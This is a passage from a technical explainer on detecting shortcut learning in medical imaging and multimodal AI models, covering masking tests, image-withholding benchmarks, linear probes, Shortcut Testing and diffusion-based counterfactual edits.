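But if the tag appears on every diseased image and no healthy one, there are no exceptions at any sample size. The tag-reading model then makes no errors, so CB-SLICE has nothing to cluster and every slice that Domino forms has an accuracy of 100%. The early COVID-19 datasets had this problem, with positive images from one source and negative ones from another. A real model trained on them would still make some mistakes, perhaps on blurred or badly cropped images. A slice discovery method would group those mistakes, and an evaluator who followed them up would investigate image quality rather than the model's reliance on image source.

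## Withholding the evidence a task requires

Even when the tag matches the disease perfectly, an evaluator can expose the tag-reading model by blacking out the lungs. A model that diagnoses from the lungs then has to guess, while the tag-reading model still gets every image right. This test works even if the evaluator doesn't suspect the tag or can't see it, as long as they know which part of the input a correct solution must use.

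### How the test works

1. Decide which part of the input a correct solution needs, such as the lungs in an X-ray or the picture in a question about a picture.
2. Remove that part from every test case and keep the labels unchanged.
3. Work out what score a model could reach by guessing.
4. Measure performance on what remains.
5. If the score is clearly above the guessing baseline, look for the cue in the remainder, for example by removing more of the input until performance falls.

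The baseline is 0.5 for AUC. For accuracy, it is the share of the most common label, which is 97% if only 3% of hip X-rays show a fracture. On a multiple-choice question with *k* options, a random guess is right 1/*k* of the time, but a model may do better by using clues in the options. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) therefore compares four conditions, in which the model gets the answer options with both the image and the question, only the image, only the question, or neither.

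Step 4 can use the existing model or a new one. Testing the existing model on masked inputs shows whether that model uses a shortcut, while training a new model on them shows only whether the dataset contains a shortcut that a model could learn. In the original tag example, where the tag agrees with the diagnosis in 90% of images, masking the lungs drops the lung-reading model to 50% and leaves the tag-reading model at 90%. A new model trained on the masked images would also reach 90%, whichever of the two models the hospital uses, so its accuracy can't show whether the hospital's model relies on the tag. Ong Ly and colleagues' method of training on shuffled pixels has the same limitation.

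### Chest X-rays without lungs

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, used both approaches on 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a public dataset, with labels for five conditions. They made five versions of the images:

- the full image
- the image with the lungs blacked out along their outline
- the image with a rectangle around the lungs blacked out
- only the lungs
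- only the rectangle

They trained a standard network on each version and tested it on all five.

Networks trained and tested on images with the whole rectangle missing still had an AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition, with the lowest for pneumonia. A simple model using only the patient's birth year, sex and the X-ray view reached 0.60 for pneumonia, so the image outside the rectangle must contain further information about the label.

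The networks trained on full images also appeared to rely on the area outside the lungs. For all five conditions, they did better on images without the lungs than on images with only the lungs. When the researchers gradually enlarged the black mask, performance on most conditions fell sharply only once it covered most of the picture.

Some of the remaining evidence may be legitimate. An enlarged heart lies between the lungs, and fluid can collect around them, so a mask that follows the lungs' outline may leave signs of both conditions visible. Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to read 75 images, three for each condition and type of masking. The images without lungs included 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found two, one of them an enlarged heart that the mask had left in view. The networks were therefore probably using something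 a doctor would not. However, this was only one reader, who also found some of the full images hard to diagnose without knowing the view.

The mask itself can carry information. A lung-shaped hole still shows the size and shape of the lungs, which disease can change. A rectangle fitted to each patient hides the shape but still shows the lungs' height and width. Blacking out the same area in every image would remove this cue but would also hide more of the surroundings.

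Masked images are also unlike anything in a normal training set, and a network's output on them may be erratic, so a drop to chance performance is hard to interpret. With only the lungs visible, the networks trained on full images performed near or below chance for three conditions. This doesn't prove that they ignored the lungs, because the black surroundings may have disrupted how they processed them.

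The same problem affects the external test. Networks trained without lungs had AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.63 on the NIH's chest X-rays, which is consistent with their cues being specific to PadChest. But these test images were complete, so the networks also faced a kind of input they had not been trained on. Networks trained on full images did not do very well either, with AUCs of 0.56 to 0.72.

### Eye photographs without the optic disc

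The second task was to detect glaucoma in photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors examine the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and compare its size with that of the cup, a hollow inside the disc. Sourget and colleagues used Chákṣu, a set of 1,345 photographs from three types of camera. The table gives the AUC for networks trained and tested on the same version of the photographs.

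| Visible part | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full image | 0.68 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except the rectangle | 0.44 |

These results look much healthier than the ones for X-rays. Performance is best with the disc alone and close to chance without it.

The researchers then tested whether the networks relied on the size of the disc, which does not indicate glaucoma unless it is compared with the cup. They took images that showed only the disc and slightly enlarged the visible area for one diagnosis but not the other. The smallest enlargement they tried raised the AUC to 1.0. Since the discs had not changed, the network must have responded to the larger visible area. It may have treated that area as a larger disc or reacted to the thin ring of unfamiliar tissue that the enlargement exposed.

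If the network does use disc size, that shortcut lies inside the region needed for a correct solution, so removing the region also removes the shortcut. The same is true of any cue that affects the whole image, such as a scanner's noise, when it is strong enough inside the region to identify the scanner. An explanation method also highlighted the edges of the photographs, where the three cameras differ, which is a further reason for doubt.

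### Judging a sentence without its context

Language researchers used this test several years earlier. In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences and judges whether the second (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. The answer should depend on both sentences. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. On two widely used datasets, it did far better than always choosing the most common label. They attributed this to patterns in the wording left by the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses.

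Poliak and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tried the same test on ten datasets and recommended it for all future ones. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), their classifier did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar patterns in hypotheses written by language models, so replacing the crowd workers with language models does not solve the problem.

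### Medical questions without the images

Multimodal models accept both images and text, so an evaluator can test their use of images by leaving the images out. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this with two sets of multiple-choice questions, JAMA and NEJM, named after medical journals. Each question combines a short case description with one or more images. The table shows accuracy with images, then without.

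| Model | JAMA | NEJM | NEJM questions that need the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6% → 82.9% | 80.9% → 67.6% | 66.3% → 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% → 74.9% | 80.0% → 65.0% | 67.4% → 37.1% |
| o3 | 84.8% → 82.7% | 80.9% → 67.0% | 61.7% → 37.7% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% → 68.9% | 66.9% → 37.3% | 46.3% → 3.4% |

The JAMA results are weak evidence of a shortcut, because a patient's history alone can be enough for a diagnosis. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark, also contains questions whose text gives most of the information needed to answer them. To avoid this problem, Gu and colleagues selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. Random guessing would score 20%, but three of the four models in the table scored about 37% without images. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, GPT-5's score without images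 fell to 20%, so it had probably relied on associations with the original options. Some of the questions may also have been in its training data, since many are online.

GPT-4o scored far below chance because it often declined to answer, which is the right response when the image is missing. An evaluator should count refusals separately from wrong answers, because otherwise a model may rank as the least capable for being cautious.

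Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, extended the test to six benchmarks, three of them medical. They report that four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average when the images were missing. This ratio gives credit for guessing. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scores 60% with images and 50% without would keep 83% of its accuracy, although it did no better than a coin toss without them. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, correct for this with

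ρ = (*a*(blind) − *c*) / (*a*(image) − *c*)

where *a*(blind) and *a*(image) are the accuracies without and with images, and *c* is the accuracy expected from guessing. The correction can matter a great deal. For one small model, two benchmarks had almost the same uncorrected ratio (0.83 and 0.85), but the corrected values were 0.27 and 0.66.

The following results come from applying the formula to some of Asadi and colleagues' published counts, with an assumed five options per question on the first two benchmarks and four on MMMU-Pro.

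| Model and benchmark | With images | Without | Uncorrected ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, MicroVQA | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| GPT-5.1, MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| GPT-5.1, MMMU-Pro | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MicroVQA | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MedXpertQA-MM | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MMMU-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |

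All six scores without images are above chance, so the basic finding holds. Asadi and colleagues also state that accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy that images added in every case, but by their own counts it did not for Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM.

Another test is to train a new model without the evidence. A small language model that cannot process images was trained on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it outperformed every multimodal model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence that the benchmark's questions contain patterns a model can exploit without the images, but it does not show whether the multimodal models used them.

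Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why ordinary training does little to discourage such shortcuts. Let *Q* be the question, *V* the image and *A* the answer. The best model that ignores the image has a higher training loss than the best model overall by exactly

*I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*) = *H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*)

where *H* measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer. Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question. If the wording gives no clue, ignoring the image costs 1 bit per question. If the wording already makes one answer 90% likely, it costs only 0.47 bits.

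### Filtering out the questions

Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed 77% of MicroVQA. But three models guessing independently among five options would remove 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions even if the text contained no clues. The filter also leaves questions on which the models' text-based guesses are wrong. With the images restored, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, below chance. Asadi and colleagues warn that scores on a filtered benchmark are useful only for comparing the models used for the filtering.

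Free-form answers make guessing much harder. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) contains 522 questions about everyday images and videos, and a correct answer must meet every criterion on a checklist. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. When these were withheld, it answered only four questions correctly in all three attempts, so text alone explains little of its score on this benchmark.

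The effect of withholding evidence also varies within a benchmark. *JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses questions from Japanese licensing examinations for 11 health professions. For commercial models, removing the images lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points on questions for physicians and by 39.8 points on those for public health nurses. The second figure is imprecise because the published percentages suggest only 36 image questions for public health nurses.

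### Blank, mismatched and erased images

How an evaluator withholds an image affects the result. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 usually scored lower when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without comment. Benchmark designers who use the first method to find questions that don't need an image may therefore miss some.

Another option is to supply the wrong image, which keeps the input looking normal but adds misleading evidence. In *EngIntervene* (2026), a benchmark of engineering problems, five models scored 4 to 20 points lower with mismatched images than with no image.

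A more precise method erases only the relevant part of an image and fills the gap with plausible tissue. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, erased lesions from several types of medical image and asked nine recent models questions such as whether a polyp was present. The models reported between 41% and 62% of the erased lesions. As a control, Gurram edited a patch of the same shape elsewhere in each image and left the lesion intact. The measure of evidence use is

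*P*(absent or refer | lesion erased) − *P*(absent or refer | other patch erased)

where "refer" means that the model passes the case to a doctor. A model that reacts only to signs of editing scores zero, as does one that always gives the same answer. The nine models scored between 0.27 and 0.47, so the lesion did influence their answers, but far from completely.

However, the erasure may have been incomplete. Two trainee physicians, who did not know which images had been edited, still reported the finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images. Their readings suggest that the erasures worked better in colonoscopy, where the models still reported 45% of the erased polyps. The study is a preprint by a single researcher, and a larger check by specialists is under way.

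### When the evidence is present

A model that succeeds without the evidence may still use it when it is available. The model from earlier sections reads the lungs in the 80% of cases where they are clear and uses the tag only in the rest. Blacking out the lungs makes every case unclear, so the model uses the tag every time and scores 90%, the same as a model that never uses the lungs. The masking test shows that both models can use the tag, but it greatly overstates how often the first one does so when the lungs are visible.

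Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took sentence pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly and edited the premise so that the correct answer changed. Models trained on both sentences often gave the new correct answer despite the misleading cue in the hypothesis. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended this approach to more tasks and found that some models do rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data.

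Ye and colleagues found a similar separation in a small multimodal model that they trained further on geometry problems. When they replaced every training diagram with a blank grey picture, the model's accuracy on tests with real diagrams still rose by 12.5 percentage points, about half the gain from training with real diagrams. When they also replaced the test diagrams with grey pictures, accuracy rose by only 1.4 points. The model therefore needed diagrams at test time to show most of the improvement, even though this training had given it no visual information.

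A single answer alone is not enough to tell whether a model used the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore compares the model's responses with and without the image as a proxy for reliance on it, then looks for signs of the same behaviour in the model's internal representations.

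## What a model encodes and whether it uses it

A network's internal representation is the list of numbers it calculates just before its output. An evaluator with access to this representation can check whether it encodes a variable such as the scanner, the hospital or the patient's age. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the variable from the representation.

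### Reading a variable from a frozen model

1. Freeze the model, so that nothing in it changes.
2. Run a set of images through it and save the representation of each one.
3. Train a linear classifier to predict the variable from the saved numbers (or a linear regression, for a quantity such as age), and test it on held-out images.
4. Compare the result with two reference points: a guess made without the image, and a network of the same design trained directly to predict the variable.

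Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, probed three chest X-ray models for age. The probes had mean errors of 11.3 to 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for always guessing the average age and 6.4 years for a network trained directly on age. The models had therefore kept some information about age without being trained to, but only a quarter to a third of what the direct network could extract.

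Interpreting the error of 11.9 years requires both reference points. It is lower than the 13.6 years that guessing gives, so the model encodes some of the information, but the 6.4-year error shows that the image contains more.

### Race in medical images

This kind of test became prominent after *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee et al., 2022) showed that networks can identify a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray. Radiologists had generally assumed this was almost impossible. For chest X-rays, the AUC for identifying Black patients was at least 0.98 on held-out images from the same collection and at least 0.95 on images from other collections. Networks could also predict race from CT scans and mammograms.

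The researchers looked for a simple explanation of how the networks predicted race and didn't find one. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses did so with an AUC of at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and build combined reached only 0.65. Networks given one-ninth of the image usually did almost as well as those given the whole. Networks could also predict race from images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

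Race is therefore a good example of a confound that people cannot see. But Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race, so their results show only that the images contain information about race. They also conclude that diagnostic models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes for different groups. That conclusion goes beyond their experiments, which they acknowledge did not establish any new disparities.

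The finding may not extend to every type of image. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, researchers could accurately predict age and sex, but not race, from ultrasound videos of the heart. Their limited success with race seemed to come from known confounders and did not transfer well between institutions.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that probes of frozen disease models for X-rays, eye photographs and skin images found significant information about age, race and sex in all of them. A model can encode this information without using it, and Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) write in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that it is unclear how to establish whether a model does use it.

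### Why encoding does not establish use

Suppose a model's representation has only two numbers. The first, *h*₁, measures signs of disease in the lungs, and the second, *h*₂, is 1 if the image has a hospital tag and 0 if it does not. The model's score is

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂

A probe can read the tag perfectly from *h*₂ alone, whatever the value of *w*₂. But the tag has no effect on the score if *w*₂ is zero, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the tag.

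Networks often encode information they don't use, because many start from general-purpose training. The network that Badgeley and colleagues used to tell hip scanners apart had learned from everyday photographs, so it cannot have learned to use the scanner as a shortcut for detecting fractures.

A probe can also succeed because the variable is correlated with the diagnosis. In the tag example, the lung-reading model is right 90% of the time, and the tag agrees with the disease in 90% of images. If the model's errors are unrelated to the tag, its yes-or-no output agrees with the tag in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of images. A probe given only that output would predict the tag with 82% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, even though the model has no information about the tag beyond its diagnosis. Probing the diseased and healthy images separately removes this effect. Within each group,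 the output is unrelated to the tag, so the probe's AUC falls to 0.5.

A failed probe is more informative than a successful one, since a model cannot rely on something its representation lacks. But a linear probe may fail even when the variable is present, either because a weighted sum cannot extract it or because the evaluator had too few examples to train the probe.

### Shortcut Testing, step by step

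To find out whether a model uses a variable, an evaluator has to change how much of it the model encodes and see what else changes. Brown and colleagues call their version of this Shortcut Testing.

1. Start with a diagnostic model, which consists of a shared network that produces the representation and a "head" that turns it into a diagnosis. Add a second head that predicts the attribute, such as age.
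2. Train both heads together. Multiply the second head's training signal by a factor *s* before it reaches the shared network.
3. Repeat this for many values of *s* and several random seeds. Brown and colleagues used 25 values between −0.1 and 0.1 with five seeds each, which gave 125 models.
4. Freeze each model and train a new linear probe to measure how strongly it encodes the attribute.
5. Measure how unevenly each model performs across values of the attribute.
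6. Discard models with poor overall performance, and calculate the correlation between encoding and unevenness across the rest.

The second step works through the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network would increase its error. Training moves the shared network's weights *θ* by

Δ*θ* = −*η* (∇*L*(diagnosis) + *s* ∇*L*(age))

where *L* is the error of each head and *η* is the step size. If *s* is positive, the network learns to represent age more clearly. If *s* is negative, the age head still tries to predict age, but the shared network moves in the direction that makes this harder. If *s* is zero, the result is an ordinary diagnostic model.

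For the fifth step, the researchers used a measure called separation. They fitted one logistic curve to patients with the disease and another to patients without it, each modeling how the chance of a positive result changes with age. Separation is the average size of the two slopes. A value of zero means that sensitivity and specificity have no steady trend with age. A value of 0.01 corresponds to a change of about 10.5% per decade in the odds of a positive result, and 0.02 to about 22%.

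Age can be legitimate evidence of disease, so Brown and colleagues use "shortcut" slightly differently from usual. They count an effect of age as a shortcut if it makes performance more uneven without considerably improving it.

### Effusion, enlarged hearts and acne

The main experiment concerned effusion, or fluid around the lungs, in the NIH's chest X-rays. Patients with effusion were only slightly older than those without it. The researchers also removed selected training images to create a biased dataset with a much larger age difference and a balanced one with almost none. The table shows the results for models without the extra head.

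| Training data | Mean age with / without effusion | AUC | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.3 / 48.2 | 0.882 | 0.011 |
| Biased | 55.8 / 44.6 | 0.901 | 0.040 |
| Balanced | 50.1 / 50.0 | 0.883 | 0.002 |

The models trained on biased data had the highest AUC and by far the most uneven performance. Their AUC advantage disappeared on test images without the same bias, so it came from the age difference.

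Brown and colleagues then ran Shortcut Testing on all three datasets and two other tasks. The rank correlation compares the order of the models on the two measures and ranges from −1 to 1.

| Condition and attribute | Data | Rank correlation | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, age | Original | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, age | Biased | −0.668 | < 0.001 |
| Effusion, age | Balanced | 0.116 | 0.22 |
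| Enlarged heart, race | Original | 0.469 | < 0.001 |
| Acne, age | Original | −0.177 | 0.075 |

The correlations for age (−0.668) and race (0.469) both point to a shortcut. Their signs differ because the researchers measured encoding differently. For age, they used the probe's error in years, which is lower when encoding is stronger, so a negative correlation means that models with more information about age performed less evenly. For race, they used the probe's AUC, which is higher when encoding is stronger, so a positive correlation has the same meaning.

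For effusion, the correlation was strong where the researchers had created a large age difference, weak where the difference was small and not significant where they had removed it, as expected if the method works. They also tested the method on handwritten digits with coloured squares. It raised a false alarm in 3 of 50 cases where colour was almost unrelated to the label, and detected the shortcut in all 50 cases where colour and label were strongly related.

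The same experiment gives the clearest evidence that encoding is a poor measure of use. Among models whose probes had an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, separation averaged 0.0016 (a difference of 1.6% per decade) for those trained on balanced data and 0.0384 (47% per decade) for those trained on biased data. An evaluator with only the probe results would have considered the two groups equivalent.

The result for race is also fairly convincing. An enlarged heart was more common among Black patients in the data (19.8%) than among White patients (11.5%), and some models that encoded less information about race were fairer without being less accurate. For effusion on the original data, fairness improved slightly as models encoded less information about age, but overall performance fell. A model that is worse at distinguishing sick from healthy patients may also have smaller differences between age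 groups, so part of that weak correlation may not be due to a shortcut.

Acne is the hardest case to interpret. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and it missed acne more often in older patients. Brown and colleagues nevertheless found no significant dependence on age encoding (−0.177) and concluded that a shortcut did not appear to be the cause. The model may miss more cases in older people because acne looks different in them or because the training data contain too few older cases. But the acne result has the same sign as the −0.224 they accepted as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, and it is not much weaker. The added head also changed the encoding of age less consistently for acne, which would make a real effect harder to detect. The result is better read as inconclusive than as evidence that the model doesn't use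 age as a shortcut.

Shortcut Testing could be applied to scanners or hospitals by measuring how error rates differ between them instead of between ages, but this would require training another 125 models for each variable. It tests the training procedure rather than one finished model, and it detects only shortcuts that make error rates uneven. Brown and colleagues point out that it doesn't measure how much harm a shortcut does.

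### Comparing directions

A cheaper approach looks at how the model's information about the cue relates to its information about the task. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, trains one linear probe for the correct label and another for the cue. Each probe has a list of weights, which defines a direction in the representation. The measure is

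|cos(*w*(label), *w*(cue))|

which is 0 if the two directions are at right angles and 1 if they lie along the same line. If they are close, changing the cue will also tend to change what the model treats as evidence for the label.

Singh trained two small language models to classify texts as positive or negative, and planted a cue in 99% of the training examples. In one version, negative texts were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. The measure ended at 0.28 for one model and 0.23 for the other, and their accuracy on ordinary text was only 70% and 61%. In another version, the texts began with "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2" depending on the label. Probes could easily detect this prefix in the representation, but the measure stayed below 0.01, and Singh reports that the models relied on it less.

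In a separate set of runs, however, one of the models scored 30 percentage points lower on texts without the prefix than on texts with it. A low value is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores a cue, particularly since Singh used a single random seed. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction between encoding and use to large pretrained models.

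### Screening every recorded variable

Probes are more useful for narrowing down a long list of variables than for proving that a model uses one. Once an evaluator has saved the representations, training another probe takes very little computing, so it is practical to try every column in the database. If the representation encodes a variable beyond what the diagnosis explains, the evaluator can then test whether the model uses it, with a stratified evaluation, a matched test set or Shortcut Testing.

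Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, combine more than 20 tests of this general kind in one software package. They describe what they are looking for as

*I*(*E*; *A* | *Y*) > 0

where *E* is the representation, *A* the attribute and *Y* the label. The condition holds if the representation contains information about the attribute even among patients with the same diagnosis. It is a general version of probing diseased and healthy images separately.

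The package counts how many tests raise an alarm. This is safer than relying on one test, because three of the 13 evaluated raised an alarm every time on artificial data with no cue. Requiring alarms from at least seven of the 12 tests that could run on this data removed the false alarms. In the main experiment, this rule caught every planted cue that shifted the affected numbers by half a standard deviation or more, but missed those that shifted them by a fifth of a standard deviation.

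The results on real chest X-rays are less clear. Linear probes detected sex in 9 of 11 combinations of model and dataset, but never detected age or race. Cajas and colleagues suggest that the models encode race in a form that linear probes miss. This is plausible, since Gichoya and colleagues had predicted race very accurately from the same two collections of X-rays by training whole networks. If Cajas and colleagues are right, an evaluator who used only linear probes could wrongly clear a model.

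The other tests support that explanation only modestly. Three tests always raise an alarm, and of the remaining ten, only two to four detected race in most models. For every model, the same tests raised alarms for age as for race, which suggests that the number of alarms depends as much on the tests' thresholds as on the attributes. Two tests that had detected even the weakest planted cue detected nothing in any of the X-ray data. The number of alarms is therefore best used as a rough way to rank variables for further testing. Cajas and colleagues caution that a model can encode an attribute without relying on it.

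### Searching without labels

All these methods need a label for the variable. If no database records the metal tag, an evaluator cannot train a probe to detect it or add a head that predicts it.

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) tries to find the relevant part of the representation without such labels. It compares images that a model correctly assigns to a class with images from other classes that the model wrongly assigns to it. Whatever the two groups share is a candidate shortcut. For the tag-reading model, the two groups would be the 450 diseased images with a tag and the 50 healthy images with a tag.

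The method then looks for a small number of directions, the columns of a matrix **A**, that capture what the images share. It reduces each representation **v** to the part that lies along those directions, **Pv**, where

**P** = **A**(**A**ᵀ**A**)⁻¹**A**ᵀ

and selects **A** to minimise

*L*(*h*(**Pv**), *y*) + *η*‖**Pv** − **v**‖²

Here *h* is the model's last layer and *y* is the class the model assigned. The first term is small if the last layer still produces that class from the reduced representation alone. The second term, weighted by *η*, keeps the reduced representation close to the original. The researchers then retrain the last layer to give correct answers from the full representation but not from the reduced one.

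They measured success by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among groups defined by the label and a known cue. They used these groups only for scoring, not in the method itself. The table compares the method with ordinary training and with a simpler way of retraining the last layer that used class labels but no information about shortcuts.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Simpler retraining | ShortcutProbe |
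|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 80.3% | 90.3% | 90.8% |
| Hair colour in portraits | 45.6% | 72.2% | 83.4% |
| Chest X-rays | 22.0% | 72.7% | 75.0% |
| Sentence pairs | 67.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% |
| Toxic comments | 58.5% | 76.6% | 79.9% |

ShortcutProbe did best on all five datasets, but most of the improvement usually came from retraining the last layer, which can be done without searching for shortcuts. On the X-rays, this simpler method accounted for 51 of the 53 points gained. ShortcutProbe also lowered average accuracy there from 90.8% to 79.0%. The search for shortcuts seems to have added a lot only for hair colour.

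Better accuracy also doesn't show that the method found the right cue. Retraining still helped when Zheng and colleagues replaced the learned directions with random ones. They note that six directions worked best on the X-rays, matching the number of known cues, but this may be a coincidence because those cues are combinations of three racial categories and two sexes. Comparing the directions with the known cues would be a more relevant test for an evaluator, but the published experiments do not include it.

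This method shares two limits with slice discovery. It doesn't label what it finds, so even with a correct direction, someone would still have to work out what the images furthest along it have in common. It also relies on the model's mistakes, so it could not isolate a tag that matched the disease perfectly.

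## Editing inputs and watching the output

A counterfactual probe directly tests whether a model uses a cue. It changes only that cue in the image, keeps the correct answer fixed, and measures how the output changes. This shows whether the tag affects the diagnosis, whereas a linear probe can show only that the model encodes the tag. Unlike Shortcut Testing, a counterfactual probe works on a single trained model without retraining.

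### Measuring the change

Let *f*(*x*) be the model's score for an image *x*, and let *x*′ be the edited image. Evaluators mostly use three measures:

- the mean change, which is the average of *f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)
- the mean absolute change, which is the average of |*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)|
- the flip rate, which is the share of images whose score crosses the decision threshold

The mean change, the mean absolute change and the flip rate each have a weakness. If the tag-reading model outputs 1 for "diseased" and 0 for "healthy", adding a tag to an untagged image raises its score by 1, and removing one lowers it by 1. These changes cancel, so the mean change over all 1,000 images is zero. The mean absolute change avoids this cancellation, but it includes every small disturbance the edit causes, so it is almost never zero, even for a model that ignores the cue. The flip rate depends on the threshold.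 With a threshold of 0.5, it counts a move from 0.49 to 0.51 but not one from 0.55 to 0.99. It helps to report all three by stratum, or at least to separate images that gained the cue from those that lost it.

In the tag example, adding a tag to the 500 untagged images changes all 500 of the tag-reading model's predictions from "healthy" to "diseased", and 450 of the new predictions are wrong. The table compares this result with the masking test for three models from earlier sections.

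| What the model uses | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with the lungs blacked out | Predictions flipped by adding a tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tag | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| The lungs | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| The lungs, and the tag when they are unclear | 98% | 90% | 20% |

Adding a tag distinguishes the first model from the third, which the masking test could not do. The lungs stay visible, so this test measures how often the tag determines the model's output in normal use.

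The test also works if every diseased image has the tag and no healthy one does, because an evaluator can create the missing cases by pasting a tag onto the healthy X-rays. The tag-reading model had a perfect score on the original images but gets all of the edited ones wrong.

Some counterfactual probes need no software, such as the experiment with surgical ink on skin lesions. The extra false alarms mean that the ink flipped the result for at least 41 of the 107 moles (38%).

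The closest equivalent in text is a contrast set, a group of test items in which someone has changed a few words, usually so that the correct answer changes too. A model that relies on a cue the edit left in place will keep giving the old answer.

### Removing a pacemaker

Removing a pacemaker from an X-ray is harder than pasting a tag into the corner, because the pacemaker lies over the chest, with wires running into the heart, and the editor has to fill in whatever was behind it. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, introduced FastDiME, a method that uses a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from noise and removing it step by step.

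1. Train a diffusion model on the type of image in question.
2. Train a classifier to recognise the device. This is separate from the diagnostic model under test.
3. Add some noise to the original image, enough to blur the details but not the anatomy.
4. Remove the noise gradually. At each step, push the image towards one that the device classifier would label "no pacemaker", while penalising differences from the original.
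5. Halfway through, start restoring the original image everywhere except where the edit has changed it most.
6. Run the diagnostic model on the original and the edited image, and compare the scores.

The push in the fourth step follows the gradient

∇ = *λ*₁∇*L*(device) + *λ*₂∇*L*(distance)

where *L*(device) is large if the classifier still detects the pacemaker, *L*(distance) is large if the image has moved far from the original, and the two weights *λ* set the balance between them. The fifth step uses a mask *M*, which is 1 where the image has changed a lot and 0 elsewhere:

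*x*(new) = *M* · *x*(edited) + (1 − *M*) · *x*(original)

The same procedure can insert a device if the target is "pacemaker" instead.

A classifier can't usefully guide edits to a very noisy image, so an earlier method, DiME, ran a complete denoising process at every step. FastDiME instead makes a single estimate of the clean image, which cut the time to process 1,000 face photographs from about 12 hours to 46 minutes.

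To test whether the probe measures reliance, Weng and colleagues wanted models that relied on a device to different degrees. The device was a pacemaker for models diagnosing an enlarged heart and a chest drain for those diagnosing a collapsed lung. The researchers selected training sets of real X-rays in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the diseased patients had the device, and trained a model on each. In the 50% set, the device was unrelated to the disease. They then edited a balanced test set, removing the device from images that had it and adding it to the others.

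| Device | Diseased training images with it | AUC, same mix | AUC, balanced | Mean absolute change | Fall when removed | Rise when added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Pacemaker | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Pacemaker | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Chest drain | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Chest drain | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
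| Chest drain | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

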